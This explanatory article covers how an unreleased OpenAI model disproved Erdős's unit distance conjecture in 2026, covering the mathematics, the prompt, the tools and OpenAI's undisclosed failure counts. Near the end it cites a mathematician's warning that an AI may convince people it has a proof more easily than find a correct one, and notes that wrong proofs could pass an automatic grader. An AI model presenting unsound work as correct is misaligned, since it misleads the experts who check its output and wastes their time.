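# How an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and what "autonomously" meant

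## The problem, the result and the announcement

The planar unit distance problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that this number can grow only slightly faster than n. Most specialists believed him for the next eighty years. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had autonomously disproved the conjecture. Outside number theorists checked the proof before the announcement, and the mathematics is not in doubt. It is less clear how much of the work, from open problem to accepted proof, the model did alone.

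### Counting unit distances

Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, which gives three pairs of points at distance 1. Four points give at most five such pairs, from two of these triangles sharing an edge, and seven give at most twelve, from a regular hexagon and its centre. According to MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to 21 points, where it is 57. The problem therefore asks how fast u(n), the largest possible number of such pairs among n points, grows as n increases.

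A row of n points spaced 1 apart has n − 1 unit pairs. A square grid has almost 2n, because every point has one neighbour to its right and another above it, except at the edges. For a million points, that is 999,999 pairs in the row and 1,998,000 in the grid.

Erdős did better by rescaling the grid so that the unit of length was no longer the spacing between neighbours. If the unit is the length of a knight's move in chess, √5 times the spacing, each point well inside the grid has eight others at unit distance instead of four, and the total rises to about 4n. The eight come from writing 5 as a sum of two squares, 1² + 2², with the signs and the order varied. Other numbers have many more such representations. Multiplying 5 by 13, then by 17, then by 29 (all primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4) doubles the count each time. The product is 32,045, and a point deep inside a large grid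 has 64 others at distance √32,045. In a grid of a thousand by a thousand points, about 25 million pairs lie at that distance, and shrinking the grid until the distance equals 1 makes them all unit pairs.

The trick is limited because the chosen distance must fit inside the grid. The product of the primes therefore cannot be much larger than n, which allows only about log n / log log n primes (using natural logarithms). Doubling the number of pairs that many times multiplies it by n^(C/log log n), for some constant C, so Erdős's grids have about n^(1 + C/log log n) unit pairs. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 very slowly as n grows.

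He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In the sharp version, u(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n. Mathematicians more often use a looser upper bound, n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that tends to 0 as n grows.

The proven upper bounds were much weaker. Erdős's bound uses the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, so any two points of the set share at most two neighbours at unit distance. If every point has d such neighbours, the n points give n·d(d − 1)/2 pairs of neighbours. No pair is counted more than twice, so this total is at most n(n − 1), which keeps d below roughly √(2n) and u(n) below a constant times n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to order n^(4/3), and since then mathematicians have improved only the constant factor. For a million points, n^(4/3)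 is 100 million.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who catalogues Erdős's questions on the site Erdős Problems, traces part of the difficulty to an example of Valtr's. Valtr defined a different way of measuring distance in the plane, under which some sets of n points have on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances. The 1984 argument also works for Valtr's distance, so any better bound has to use a property of ordinary distance that Valtr's lacks.

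Other results seemed to support Erdős's conjecture. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann proved that for most ways of measuring length, in a technical sense of "most", n points in the plane have at most n log₂ n unit pairs, well within the bound he had conjectured. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026) cites their work as evidence for the conjecture before disproving it.

### Why a tiny exponent is enough

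The new theorem is that for some fixed δ greater than 0, and for infinitely many n, there are n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs. This contradicts Erdős's bound because δ is fixed, while his extra term in the exponent, C/log log n, shrinks toward 0 as n grows. For any constant C, n^(1+δ) exceeds the bound once log log n is greater than C/δ. The theorem also contradicts the looser version, because a term that tends to 0 eventually stays below δ. The conjecture covers every large n, so infinitely many exceptions refute it even if they are far apart.

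The model's proof leaves δ unspecified. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, worked out a value for their own simplified version of the argument, and it came to about 6.24 × 10^−38. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, tightened the steps and reached 0.014. Here is that figure beside the exponent of Erdős's grids, with C set to 1 for illustration:

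| Number of points n | Grid exponent, 1 + 1/log log n | Sawin's exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^10 | 1.319 | 1.014 |
| 10^100 | 1.184 | 1.014 |
| 10^(1,000,000) | 1.068 | 1.014 |
| 10^(10^31) | 1.0138 | 1.014 |

With these numbers, the old formula gives the larger value until n has more than 10^30 digits. With δ at 6.24 × 10^−38, the crossover comes at a far larger n, but the conjecture is false in either case.

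The result doesn't help with arranging a few hundred points. MathWorld illustrates the new kind of construction with a piece that has 625 points and 2,800 pairs at unit distance. An ordinary 25 by 25 grid, rescaled so that a distance of √65 becomes the unit, has 3,144 such pairs.

Mathematicians summarize the question with the unit distance exponent, the limit superior of log u(n)/log n, which is roughly the smallest power of n that u(n) does not outgrow. Erdős conjectured that it is exactly 1. Its true value is still unknown, but Sawin proved that it is at least 1.014, and the 1984 bound shows that it is at most 4/3. By 25 May, contributors to the forum MathOverflow, some of them working with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had posted arguments for lower bounds as high as 1.0358, which are collected on the reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent*. Sawin also showed that this general method cannot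 prove a lower bound above about 1.243.

### The standing of the problem

In *Problems and Results in Combinatorial Geometry*, a survey from the first half of the 1980s, Erdős offered 500 dollars for a proof or disproof of two old conjectures: the sharp unit distance bound and a related conjecture about how many different distances n points must determine. He offered 250 dollars for the looser unit distance bound. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* dates the increase to 500 dollars to around 1995, but the survey included that offer about a decade earlier.

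The prize is a poor measure of the problem's importance. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) cited a 2005 handbook by Brass, Moser and Pach, who considered the problem perhaps the best known in the field and the easiest to explain. Noga Alon, a Princeton combinatorialist, had heard Erdős mention it in many lectures and thought it fair to assume that everyone in the field had tried to solve it.

Mathematicians had worked hard on the unit distance problem and made little progress. In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch contrasted it with the sister problem on distinct distances. Mathematicians made steady progress on that problem for decades, until Larry Guth and Nets Katz nearly settled it in 2011. On unit distances, they wrote many papers but barely improved the bounds after 1984. So OpenAI's model had resolved a well-known question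 that many people had worked on. But most experts thought the conjecture was true, so few had spent much time looking for a counterexample.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released four documents on 20 May 2026. In the first, a blog post announcing the result, the company made its central claim that, for the first time, a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics had been "solved autonomously by AI". OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, scaffolded to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem in particular.

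The second document was the proof, with OpenAI as its only author. Mathematicians call this file the AI proof, although most of its text was edited after the model produced it. Alon and colleagues explain in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", which ordinarily means a single run from one prompt with no human reply in between, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The file also contains the prompt and the model's final answer, which takes up about three pages and which OpenAI says is verbatim. Smithsonian magazine therefore overstated the case when it reported that the company had not released the model's original output. OpenAI has withheld the full reasoning that came before the answer, and outsiders have only the third document, an abridged and rewritten version of that reasoning.

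The companion paper was the fourth. Its nine authors, all from outside OpenAI, are Alon, Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood. They give a shorter proof, and then each comments on the result. Gowers, a Fields medallist, calls it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Sawin's paper with the exponent 1.014 appeared separately on the same day.

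On episode 20 of the OpenAI Podcast, in June 2026, three of the company's reasoning researchers, Alexander Wei, Hongxun Wu and Lijie Chen, talked about running the model and checking the proof. Gasarch identifies Chen as the person who used the model.

The nine mathematicians are a more reliable source on the proof, which they checked themselves, than on how the model produced it. For that they presumably had to rely on OpenAI, as does everyone else outside the company. The AI critic Gary Marcus has argued that the result was AI-assisted, not AI-generated.

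In 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, embarrassed the company by claiming that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had only found solutions that were already in the literature. Bloom, whose site had listed the problems as open, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". About seven months later, he co-wrote the companion paper.

### The AI terms

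OpenAI's description of the model uses several technical terms. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to build an answer of any length. When given a hard problem, a plain language model starts its answer immediately.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to think at length before it answers. It does this by writing a long working text, called a chain of thought, in which it may try a special case, run into a contradiction, go back and try another approach. Because the network computes each new fragment from the text so far, later steps can use the partial results it has written down. When OpenAI released o1, its first major reasoning model, in 2024, its researchers Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya and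 Hunter Lightman described this mix of chains of thought and backtracking in an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

Models learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure marks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the network to make the kinds of writing that led to high marks more likely. In the simplest case, the procedure only compares the final answer with a known one. Nobody has to write example chains of thought for the network to copy, and it can develop habits such as rechecking a step simply because they lead to higher marks.

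Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, as do many separate attempts at the same question. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

A scaffold is software around the model that organises the work. It might split a problem into parts, send each part to the model hundreds of times, have other copies of the model criticise the results and feed the most promising ones back in. This can find things that a single run of the same model would miss, but part of the credit for the search then goes to the engineers who designed the scaffold. A scaffold built for one problem can also include a good deal of human insight about where to look. OpenAI says the model produced this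 proof without a scaffold that searches through proof strategies.

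## What kind of model it was

In its announcement, OpenAI called the model a "general-purpose reasoning model" and did not name it. The only other details it gave were that the model had not been trained specifically for mathematics, given scaffolding, or aimed at this problem.

Developers train a general-purpose model on many subjects and intend it for many kinds of work, so the same model can draft a letter, repair a program or attempt a proof. OpenAI's use of the term does not rule out extensive training in mathematics.

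### How much mathematics it had learned

OpenAI's denial that the model was trained specifically for mathematics seems to exclude two possibilities. One is that it was trained on little besides mathematics. The other is that its developers started with a general model and finished with a long period of training in mathematics, accepting that it would get worse at other things.

OpenAI's wording allows for broad training that included a lot of mathematics. Language models learn from huge collections of text, and textbooks, lecture notes and research papers are available online. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning, because many answers are easy to check. OpenAI has not said what share of this model's training was mathematical, and either five or forty per cent would fit its wording.

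The model's answer shows that it could draw on a lot of mathematics. The answer, as printed in *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, begins with a "standard form" of the Golod–Shafarevich argument, which mathematicians use to show that certain chains of number fields never end. It then applies Shafarevich's relation-rank estimate, Chebotarev's theorem and a bound of Minkowski's, with no references and little explanation. Students usually meet these results in graduate courses on algebraic number theory, if at all. Even if the model looked some of them up online, it still had to combine them correctly, which it did in three pages.

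In the OpenAI Podcast's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, Wei, Wu and Chen said they wanted to take their new model "on a test drive", so they gave it some very hard mathematics problems. They said they had also been using it for their own work in Codex, in place of the model Codex normally ran, and that it worked well there, which is some evidence that it was good at more than mathematics.

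The remark about Codex is the best public evidence that the model was general, because a system that could only do mathematics would make a poor coding assistant. But it is an informal remark by people who had worked with the model, and the announcement contains no test results from outside mathematics. When the podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, asked whether progress in mathematics accompanies progress on other kinds of problems, Wei called that "the hypothesis". The announcement went further, suggesting that the same abilities would be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine.

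### Tools and other software around the model

OpenAI specifically denied that scaffolding software steered the model through a search of proof strategies. On the podcast, one of the researchers said more broadly that the original model had needed no scaffolding at all, and that it gave staff the answer when they asked it to do the problem.

Wu's advice to other researchers suggests why they might have preferred to work this way. He had sometimes gotten worse results by splitting a problem into smaller ones than by giving a model the whole question, because his way of splitting it wasn't the best one. People's expectations about how to solve a problem save time, he said, but they are often wrong. A scaffold that divides up the work has such expectations built into it, which could have been a handicap on a conjecture that most experts wrongly believed.

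The model had tools. Mayne asked whether it had used any, and mentioned Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One of the guests replied that the model had worked in "a general ChatGPT setup", much like Codex, where it could visit websites and write and run Python programs. He didn't think it had written any code for this problem, and nobody on the podcast described it as using Lean.

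The model did use the web. Chen recalled that it began there by looking up "unit" in the Cambridge dictionary. He found this a little ridiculous, and took it as the model checking that it had understood the question. The lookup was hardly necessary, because the prompt defines the pairs to be counted by a formula that sets their distance equal to 1.

This is the only lookup the researchers described. It shows that the model used its web access, but not whether it went on to read anything about number theory, which matters for how independent its work was. Other OpenAI models do read the literature. Commenting on a later proof from the company, Bloom observed that the AI generally starts by finding and reading all the papers related to a problem.

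OpenAI sent the model's output to what it calls an AI grading pipeline, which judges whether a solution is correct. Staff began to examine this solution carefully only after the pipeline reported high confidence in it. The grading cannot have shaped the argument, because OpenAI printed the answer the model gave before any grading took place.

Still, producing many answers and keeping one that a grader accepts is a simple way to search for a proof. Whether that happened here depends on how many answers to this problem the pipeline graded, and OpenAI's statement on its use of AI doesn't give the number. It probably didn't have to be large, because in OpenAI's later tests the model solved the problem about half the time with enough test-time compute.

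Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described the whole procedure as "a straightforward query to a chatbot". That is about right for the setup, except that ChatGPT customers could not have used this model.

### Two other ways to build a mathematical AI

Some systems search for formal proofs. The best known is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024. It combines a language model with Lean. The model proposes a step, Lean accepts or rejects it, and a search procedure builds on the accepted steps until the proof is complete. People then have to check only that the formal statement matches the original problem, not the logic of the proof. But everything must be written in Lean, including the background theorems, and people translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand. OpenAI's model wrote its proof in ordinary mathematical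 prose. It could cite any theorem in a few words, but number theorists then had to read the proof and decide whether it was right.

Other systems coordinate many agents, which are copies of a model that each do part of a task. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for about fifty years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, 64 agents worked in parallel. Under the prompt, most of them weren't told which approach looked most promising, so that they would explore independently, and others had to look for flaws in each candidate proof using a list of typical errors. The prompt also told the model to assume that a proof existed, not to check online whether anyone had found one, and to work for at least eight hours before giving up,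 though it needed less than one hour. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland called most of this prompt "scaffolding".

As Sutherland uses the word, a scaffold can be a few paragraphs of instructions rather than a separate program, provided the model can start and direct other agents. By that standard, the prompt for the unit distance problem contains very little scaffolding. It contains a definition of the problem, the criteria for a proof or a disproof, and a warning that partial progress is not enough. The warning is the only part it clearly shares with the July prompt. The unit distance prompt does not divide the labour, suggest methods or set a minimum working time.

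### Whether OpenAI aimed it at this problem

A company can aim a system at one problem during training, for example by having it practise on closely related questions, or when running it, by supplying hints or selected papers. OpenAI's third denial appears to cover both. The company says it was evaluating the model on a collection of Erdős problems, as part of a broader effort to find out whether advanced models can contribute to research, and that in this case the model produced a proof. On the podcast, Wu said the team hadn't really chosen the problem, and one of the guests added that they had been testing two internal models side by side.

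The model's training text may well have included the literature on unit distances. Mathematicians have written about the problem for eighty years, and much of that writing is online, where developers gather training text. The model could have learned about Erdős's grids and the 1984 upper bound this way, but not the counterexample, because nobody had published one.

The broader effort is harder to assess because OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether earlier results on Erdős problems influenced how it trained this model. OpenAI evidently wanted its models to do well on research mathematics, and companies often train their models to improve at whatever they measure. If OpenAI used the earlier results to decide which kinds of practice to give the model, that would not count as targeting the unit distance problem "in particular", but it would make the success less of a by-product of general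 training than OpenAI suggested.

### The Olympiad model of 2025

OpenAI had described an earlier model in almost the same terms. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. Scientific American credited the work to Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown and called the system a general-purpose reasoning model.

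According to Wei's statement at the time, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The proofs earned 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Wei said the team had achieved this through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and "not via narrow, task-specific methodology".

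The page for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* contrasts the team's approach with formal verification tools, which the team didn't use. It also says the model responded that it couldn't solve the sixth problem. This is useful in a system that will later be given open questions, where most attempts fail and a confident false proof can waste days of an expert's time.

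The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes Brown as saying that o1 thought for seconds, OpenAI's Deep Research tool for minutes, and the new model for hours. He attributed the result to "new experimental general-purpose techniques" but didn't explain them.

Progress had been fast. Wei recalled on the podcast that when he became interested in reasoning, around the start of 2024, models were struggling with grade-school mathematics. On Wei's first day at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win Olympiad gold. Wei thought the team might manage it by April 2025 if they pushed, and they had a really good model in June.

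This recollection complicates the word "general-purpose" a little, because the team was working towards a particular mathematical goal, even if its techniques were general. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company had optimised the system "very little" for the Olympiad, which is a weaker claim than not at all. OpenAI's denial about the 2026 model was unqualified and may be accurate, but the earlier case shows that people can develop a general model with mathematics very much in mind.

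Wei worked on both models. Chen, then an assistant professor at Berkeley, decided to join OpenAI after seeing what Wei's team had done in 2025, including in the programming Olympiad. With both models, the researchers also stressed the value of letting the model think for a long time. The 2026 model seems to descend from the Olympiad one, though none of the three researchers described it that way on the podcast.

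Wei said at first that OpenAI did not plan to release the Olympiad model or anything like it for several months, and that GPT-5, which was due soon, was unrelated. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at the company, later said that a "much better version" of the Olympiad model would come out in the following months. When Gary Marcus asked whether it would be specialized, Tworek replied that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model. The system that disproved Erdős's conjecture could be a version of this successor, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it.

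### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's documents on the unit distance result don't give the model's name, its size, its training data or the cost of the run.

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values in the network that training adjusts. OpenAI has not disclosed this number for the model, which is unremarkable because it has generally kept the figure secret for its leading commercial models too.

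The announcement of the disproof doesn't give even a general description of the model's training data, which OpenAI normally publishes for a released model. The safety report for *GPT-5.6*, for example, mentions diverse datasets that include publicly available information from the internet, though that is too vague to establish how much mathematics a model was trained on.

There is only a rumour about the cost. The newsletter Latent.Space's *OpenAI GPT-next disproves 80 year old Erdős planar unit distance problem* repeated speculation that the run had taken less than 32 hours or cost less than 1,000 dollars. A cost of that order is believable, because when OpenAI published ten further mathematical results in August, it estimated that the text its model generated to find all ten solutions would cost roughly 2,000 dollars at customer prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the cost of a successful run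 excludes the cost of training the model and of any failed runs on other Erdős problems.

### Whether the public ever got the model

The same newsletter repeated a guess that the model was GPT-5.6. The timing fits. In early May the researchers were trying out a new model and already using it for everyday coding, as one might with a product close to release. In June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called its strongest model yet, and general release followed in July. One of the researchers also predicted on the podcast that people would soon be able to get results like this one at home. This evidence is circumstantial and would fit equally well if the model had been an experimental relative of GPT-5.6 that never became a product.

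OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, posted on 1 August, credits the ten new results to an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. It says only that the earlier unit distance disproof came from evaluating "an unreleased model". This wording doesn't rule out GPT-5.6, which was unreleased in May. It counts slightly against Astra, since OpenAI named Astra a few lines later and had an obvious reason to credit it with the disproof too.

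OpenAI released Astra to the public in September. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and presents two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. It doesn't connect Astra with the unit distance problem.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have identified the model that disproved the conjecture or said whether it ever released that model under any name.

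## The prompt and the choice of problem

OpenAI printed the model's prompt in *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, just above the answer. The prompt is less than a page long, and OpenAI says an AI wrote it. The company doesn't say which AI, what instructions it received, or whether anyone edited the prompt.

### What the prompt contained

The prompt defines u(n) in slightly different notation. The model had to prove or disprove the sharp version of Erdős's conjecture, which bounds u(n) by n^(1 + C/log log n). A proof had to show that some C works for every sufficiently large set of points, and a disproof had to show that, for every C, the bound fails for arbitrarily large sets.

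Using the sharp version made a disproof slightly easier. Suppose the model had found sets of points with n^(1 + 1/√(log log n)) unit pairs. For any C, that number exceeds Erdős's bound once log log n is greater than C², so this result would have fully disproved the sharp version. It would not have disproved the looser conjecture, n^(1+o(1)), because the extra term in the exponent still shrinks to 0. The model found sets for which that term is at least a fixed δ > 0, which refutes both versions, so it proved more than the prompt required.

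The prompt also clarifies that pairs are unordered and logarithms are natural. Its warning about partial progress lists some results that would not be enough, including any upper bound with an exponent slightly below 4/3. OpenAI added a note under the prompt saying that the warning doesn't reflect the mathematical value of such results, and that such a bound would be a major advance. The warning makes more sense as a rule for a test, since a grader can mark a full resolution right or wrong but would have to judge how much a partial result is worth.

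The prompt suggests no methods, but it does identify the problem as Erdős's, which is probably enough for a model trained on a lot of mathematics to recognise it. The references to 4/3 also reveal roughly what the best known bound was.

The prompt omits the fact that the problem was open, which may have helped. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problems seem easier. The model that disproved the conjecture was newer and could have found out online that the problem was unsolved, so the omission may not have mattered. OpenAI hasn't said whether the omission was deliberate.

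### Leaving the answer open

In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. His first hint for this proof is to look for a counterexample. Although the only alternative is to look for a proof, Gowers argues that this hint was worth more than one bit of information, because experts would have found it surprising. In information theory, learning that something is true when you had given it a probability of p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit if p is one half and about 4.3 bits if p is one in twenty.

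Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. If the conjecture were true, no distance could occur much more than n times among n points. Since n points form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, there would have to be nearly n different distances, up to a constant factor. Guth and Katz had proved that there are. Gowers took this as a sign that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture too, although a true consequence doesn't show that the conjecture itself is true.

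Wood, another of the nine authors, goes further. She believes that if the same experts had been assembled a month earlier and asked to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody can test this, and it is easier to believe after seeing the answer. But she adds that without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group.

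The prompt left open whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, so the model had to decide for itself where to spend its effort. According to Shankar, most of its thinking went into trying to build a counterexample. If OpenAI had asked for one, it would have given the model a hint that most experts lacked. Asking for a proof would have sent the model after something that doesn't exist.

The wording may even have leaned slightly toward proving the conjecture. The affirmative answer comes first, and the only specific bounds in the warning are upper bounds, which someone seeking a proof would try to improve. OpenAI's July prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture was much less neutral, since it told the model to assume that a proof existed.

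### What "one shot" means

Alon and colleagues use "one-shot" to distinguish the model's original mathematics from the later editing with Codex. One of the researchers used the term similarly on the OpenAI Podcast, when he pointed out that people can ask a model follow-up questions about its proof, so that it is "not just one-shot problem solving". In machine learning, "one-shot" sometimes means that a prompt includes one worked example for the model to imitate, but this prompt has no examples.

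"One shot" here means that no human replies before the model answers. The model can still look things up and abandon any number of ideas along the way, and this one tried many that didn't work.

The record supports the claims that the proof came from one prompt and from one run. It contradicts two claims that are easily confused with these, that OpenAI made only one attempt at this problem and that it attempted only one problem.

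OpenAI published a single prompt with the answer. The answer concludes that no constants can satisfy "the proposed upper bound", which states the negative resolution in nearly the same terms as the prompt. This match doesn't rule out that staff had tried other wordings in other runs.

The evidence that the solution came from one uninterrupted run is the footnote by Alon and colleagues and the researchers' account on the podcast. Even the model's full reasoning would not prove this. If someone stopped the model, deleted its last few pages and let it continue from an earlier point, the finished text could still look uninterrupted. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and if it had, its statement that the model solved the problem "in a completely automated fashion" would be false.

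OpenAI's models probably attempted this problem more than once. When Mayne asked on the podcast who had pressed Enter, Chen named Wu and himself. The explanation given was that they had been testing two different internal models and "we both saw some correct solutions". The remark is loose, but it most naturally means that each of them got a correct solution from a different model. That would make at least two runs, and "some" may mean there were more.

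OpenAI's announcement mentions only one model. The company hasn't identified the other model, published that model's proof or explained how it chose which answer to publish. A second success makes it less likely that the published proof was a fluke. But two models from the same company probably share much of their training, so this is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be.

**One problem attempted.** This claim is false by OpenAI's own account, since the company tested the model on a whole collection of Erdős problems.

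### Which problems OpenAI tried

Wu said on the podcast that the team wanted to find the upper limit of the model's ability, so it used "a selected subset of Erdős problems". His remark that they hadn't really chosen the problem is consistent with this if he meant that nobody had singled out unit distances. But a person or some software still had to select the subset. OpenAI has not published the list, the number of problems on it or the reasons for including each one. Quanta Magazine counted 652 open problems in Bloom's database in August 2026, so the subset could have contained ten problems or several hundred.

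The unit distance problem was an obvious candidate for testing the model's limits. On 16 April 2026, about a month before OpenAI's announcement, Bloom had included it in his blog post "Top 10 Erdős Problems". AI systems had recently solved several much easier Erdős problems, and some people had concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial questions nobody had bothered to answer. Bloom wrote the post to correct them. He chose only one problem from discrete geometry, and preferred unit distances to distinct distances because the distinct distances problem was no longer really open. He expected AI to make some progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

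OpenAI may have taken the problem from Bloom's post, though the timing would have been tight. The companion paper's bibliography gives 9 May as the date its authors consulted the problem's page on Bloom's site, so the model had probably found its proof within about three weeks of the post. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the post, and the company could easily have found the problem elsewhere, since it is one of Erdős's best known.

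Litt, an algebraic geometer and another of the nine authors, thinks AI has produced its best autonomous mathematics by working through lists like this. Human mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while AI companies run their models on entire lists and solve some of the problems. Litt describes this as a vast expansion of the attention mathematical problems receive.

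This helps explain the success on unit distances, even though the problem had not been neglected. A mathematician who spends a year looking for a counterexample to a widely believed conjecture risks wasting that year, whereas a company that adds the problem to a list risks only a few more runs, so it doesn't need any particular reason to think the conjecture is false.

### The failures OpenAI didn't report

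Litt's account implies that most of the problems on such a list remain unsolved. OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how many runs failed on this one. In the sceptical essay *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca calls the denominator "doubly hidden" because both numbers are missing, and warns that "One shot is not one attempt". vzocca argues that one correct proof in ten attempts could lead to the same announcement as one in ten thousand, although the tools would be very different.

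For the unit distance problem, the true figure is probably much closer to one in ten. OpenAI later measured a success rate of about one half when the model had enough computation, and at that rate ten runs in a row would all fail only about once in a thousand tries. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, however, points out that OpenAI could have run the problem many times before it got a solution. That remains possible, particularly if the early runs had less computing time.

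The success rate on this problem reveals little about the rest of the collection, because OpenAI measured it on a problem that it already knew the model could solve. Other groups have published the number of problems they tried. Quanta Magazine gives the figures for two Google DeepMind projects, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives those for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Problems tried | Problems solved |
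| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4, plus 9 old solutions found in the literature |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 68 | 2 at first, 5 after extra attempts |
| OpenAI's model, May 2026 | Not disclosed | At least 1 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against treating DeepMind's January results, 13 successes out of 700 problems, as a success rate for proofs. Most of the 13 were solutions found in existing literature, and the 700 were problems that Bloom's database labelled as open, which doesn't mean that anyone had confirmed they were. In May, DeepMind considered only problems that people had already translated into formal logic.

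The test of Astra is the cleanest of the three. The researchers picked the 68 problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, so they couldn't quietly drop the failures from the count. They budgeted $300 for each problem and formally verified every solution. Astra solved two, which works out at roughly $10,000 per solved problem. Four other models solved none.

Astra came out about four months after OpenAI announced the disproof, and it still failed on most of these problems. The model that OpenAI tested in May probably failed on most of the problems in OpenAI's collection too, unless those problems were easier or OpenAI spent far more on each. This is a guess based on another model's results, and OpenAI could settle it by publishing how many problems its model solved.

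A model can also fail in a worse way, by producing a convincing proof that is wrong. Wood warns that the unit distance result "does not show us all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been mistaken. She thinks it will often be easier for an AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared for this.

Not every failure is of this kind. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), researchers report all eight of their trials on another of Erdős's conjectures, which mathematicians had already disproved for the real numbers. Seven trials produced correct proofs. In the eighth the argument was incomplete, and the model didn't present it as finished. (Each trial used three rounds of prompting, so these proofs were not one-shot in the sense used here.)

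OpenAI hasn't reported how many wrong proofs its model produced for the collection, or how many of those the automatic grader approved. The theorem is true whatever the numbers are, but if the grader approved twenty wrong proofs for every right one, the staff who picked out the right one did a much larger share of the work.

### Whether someone tuned the prompt

Some sceptics suspect that OpenAI arrived at its prompt by trial and error. In the comments on Gasarch's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, an anonymous reader argued that companies don't leave such expensive experiments unattended. The reader was certain that OpenAI had tried more than one prompt and adjusted the system after each failure until it succeeded. The reader added that the company had a financial motive to exaggerate before selling shares to the public.

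Another commenter replied that the prompt was AI-generated and allowed either answer, and that OpenAI's description of the process as completely automated suggested that nobody had kept rewriting the prompt. This commenter assumed that OpenAI had tried other open problems and was publicising its most notable success. The sceptic was not persuaded, but offered no evidence about this run. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* refers to "the successful prompt", which might suggest that there were unsuccessful ones, but the article doesn't mention any.

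The prompt doesn't look heavily tuned. People who tune a prompt for a hard problem tend to add suggestions about methods or instructions for checking the work, and this one has neither. It looks more like a template, since it would work for almost any conjecture that is either true or false if someone replaced the definition and the two descriptions of what to prove. That is what one would expect if OpenAI had an AI write prompts for the whole collection. The model's later success rate also makes it less likely that the result depended on lucky wording, although OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which prompt it used in those tests.

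Staff could still have tuned the template. They might, for example, have added the warning about partial progress after earlier models kept producing partial results on other Erdős problems. That would be human work that may have improved the model's chances, but it wouldn't have given the model any information about unit distances. A log of every prompt and every run on this problem would settle the matter, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

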